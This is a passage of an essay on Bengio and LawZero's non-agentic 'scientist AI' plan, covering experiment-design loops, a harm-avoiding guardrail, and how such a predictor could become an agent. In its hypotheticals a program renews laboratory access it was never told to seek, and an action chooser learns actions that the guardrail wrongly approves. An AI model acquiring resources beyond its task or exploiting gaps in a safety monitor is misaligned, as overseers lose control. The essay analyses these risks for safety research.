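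If someone swapped the labels on the machines for Tests A and B, no single component would have to respond. But the unexpected results would enter the dataset, the updated predictor would learn what each label now means, and the generator would change its proposals. The cycle as a whole would adapt to keep gaining information, so it counts as an agent by the causal test of Kenton and colleagues. It also keeps records between rounds and can act on the world through the laboratory.

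This alone is no cause for alarm, because any competent research institute would pass the same test. But it matters how much the people in the cycle decide. The cycle pursues their goals, with the system's help, if they choose the questions, read the designs and sometimes reject them. If they run whatever the guardrail approves, or hand the work to robots, the cycle pursues the goals in the code, which are to gain information and avoid the specified harm.

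The part about harm is a goal in a stronger sense than expected information gain, because it is a preference over states of the world. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail is "a kind of agentic thing" whose single goal is to avoid dangerous actions. He and his colleagues leave it to people to specify the harmful event. They consider choosing it well a very difficult problem, which their paper doesn't solve. Bengio said in the interview that society should set the threshold.

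These choices can be difficult in medicine. The July paper assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option and says that cases where withholding carries risks need separate analysis. Withholding approval for a trial protects its participants but may leave thousands of patients with a worse treatment. If the designers define harm as injury to participants, the guardrail will not count harm to those patients. If they include deaths from the disease, it may approve a trial that some people would consider unethical.

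Bengio and his colleagues accept that a complete system may be agentic, as long as its agency is in code that people can read. This is an advantage because an auditor can check whether the code maximizes expected information gain or the number of approvals. But the auditor can't tell from the criterion alone everything a program will do to pursue it. For example, a program instructed to maximize the information gained over three weeks will spend the first week renewing its access to a laboratory, even though that step isn't in the instruction. The 2025 generator avoids this because its reward covers only one experiment, but it also has no incentive to propose tests whose benefits come later.

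### Whether a disinterested system falls behind

Critics have long argued that an AI that only answers questions will be less capable than one that can act to find things out. Rob Wiblin raised this objection when he interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, and added a practical version of it. Language models once knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and they needed a lot of extra training before they could act competently. A predictor might have the same trouble using a laboratory.

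Bengio replied that the predictor can learn without acting itself, from records of what any other agent did and what happened next. He also thinks its explicit, structured reasoning might make it more capable than current models. This has yet to be shown, and Bengio said LawZero's first experiments would test whether small models become more honest without losing ability.

Learning from other people's records works best when they have already tried something similar. A new instrument may behave in ways that no record describes, and somebody then has to run a test and adjust. Retraining a large model after each result would be slow. Bengio notes that new results could quickly be added to the text of the next query instead. A single such update is harmless, but a program that makes one after every result and uses each answer to choose the next test is close to the loop that the 2025 plan was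 meant to avoid. A laboratory may have to give up some speed to keep the system non-agentic.

The evidence doesn't show how large the loss would be. *TasteVal* tested what happens when the designer doesn't run the experiments, but every designer in it was pursuing a high score. A direct test would give the same data and budget to a goal-directed researcher and to a disinterested predictor whose scaffold ranks experiments by expected information gain, then compare the two.

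### Plans inside honest answers

A predictor without goals can still describe the plans of someone who has them. If a user asks what an excellent pharmacologist would do next, the correct answer might be that the pharmacologist would first renew their access to the laboratory. A program that carries out such answers acquires the pharmacologist's goals. Bengio and colleagues recognized in 2025 that users could turn the system into an agent this way, deliberately or not.

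After the November 2025 talk, someone in the audience asked whether predicting agents well makes a system capable of agency. Bengio answered that people can turn the predictor into an agent by asking what an agent would do, but that they control this and can avoid it by asking only about facts. The 2025 generator fits this advice, since calculating expected information gain doesn't require asking what any scientist would do.

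But a program can also use answers to factual questions to plan. It could use a predictor to estimate how likely each available action is to lead to a particular goal, then take the action with the highest probability. Wiblin mentioned this as a criticism of the original proposal. Bengio now intends to build agents in much this way, with the predictor also estimating whether each action would meet a safety goal.

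He warns that if the part that chooses actions is trained separately from the guardrail, it could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. An experiment generator optimized to find informative designs could do the same. He proposes using one network for both jobs and training it not to strongly favor actions whose harm the guardrail can't estimate reliably. He believes the mathematics behind the predictor will extend to this agent.

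Even a reliable guardrail would stop only what its designers had defined as harm. The July paper suggests that harmful events could include escaping human oversight or accumulating resources beyond a set limit. Renewing laboratory access for two more weeks is unlikely to count as either. If the program then tried to reserve the laboratory for a year or asked for a second one, the guardrail would need a preset limit to stop it.
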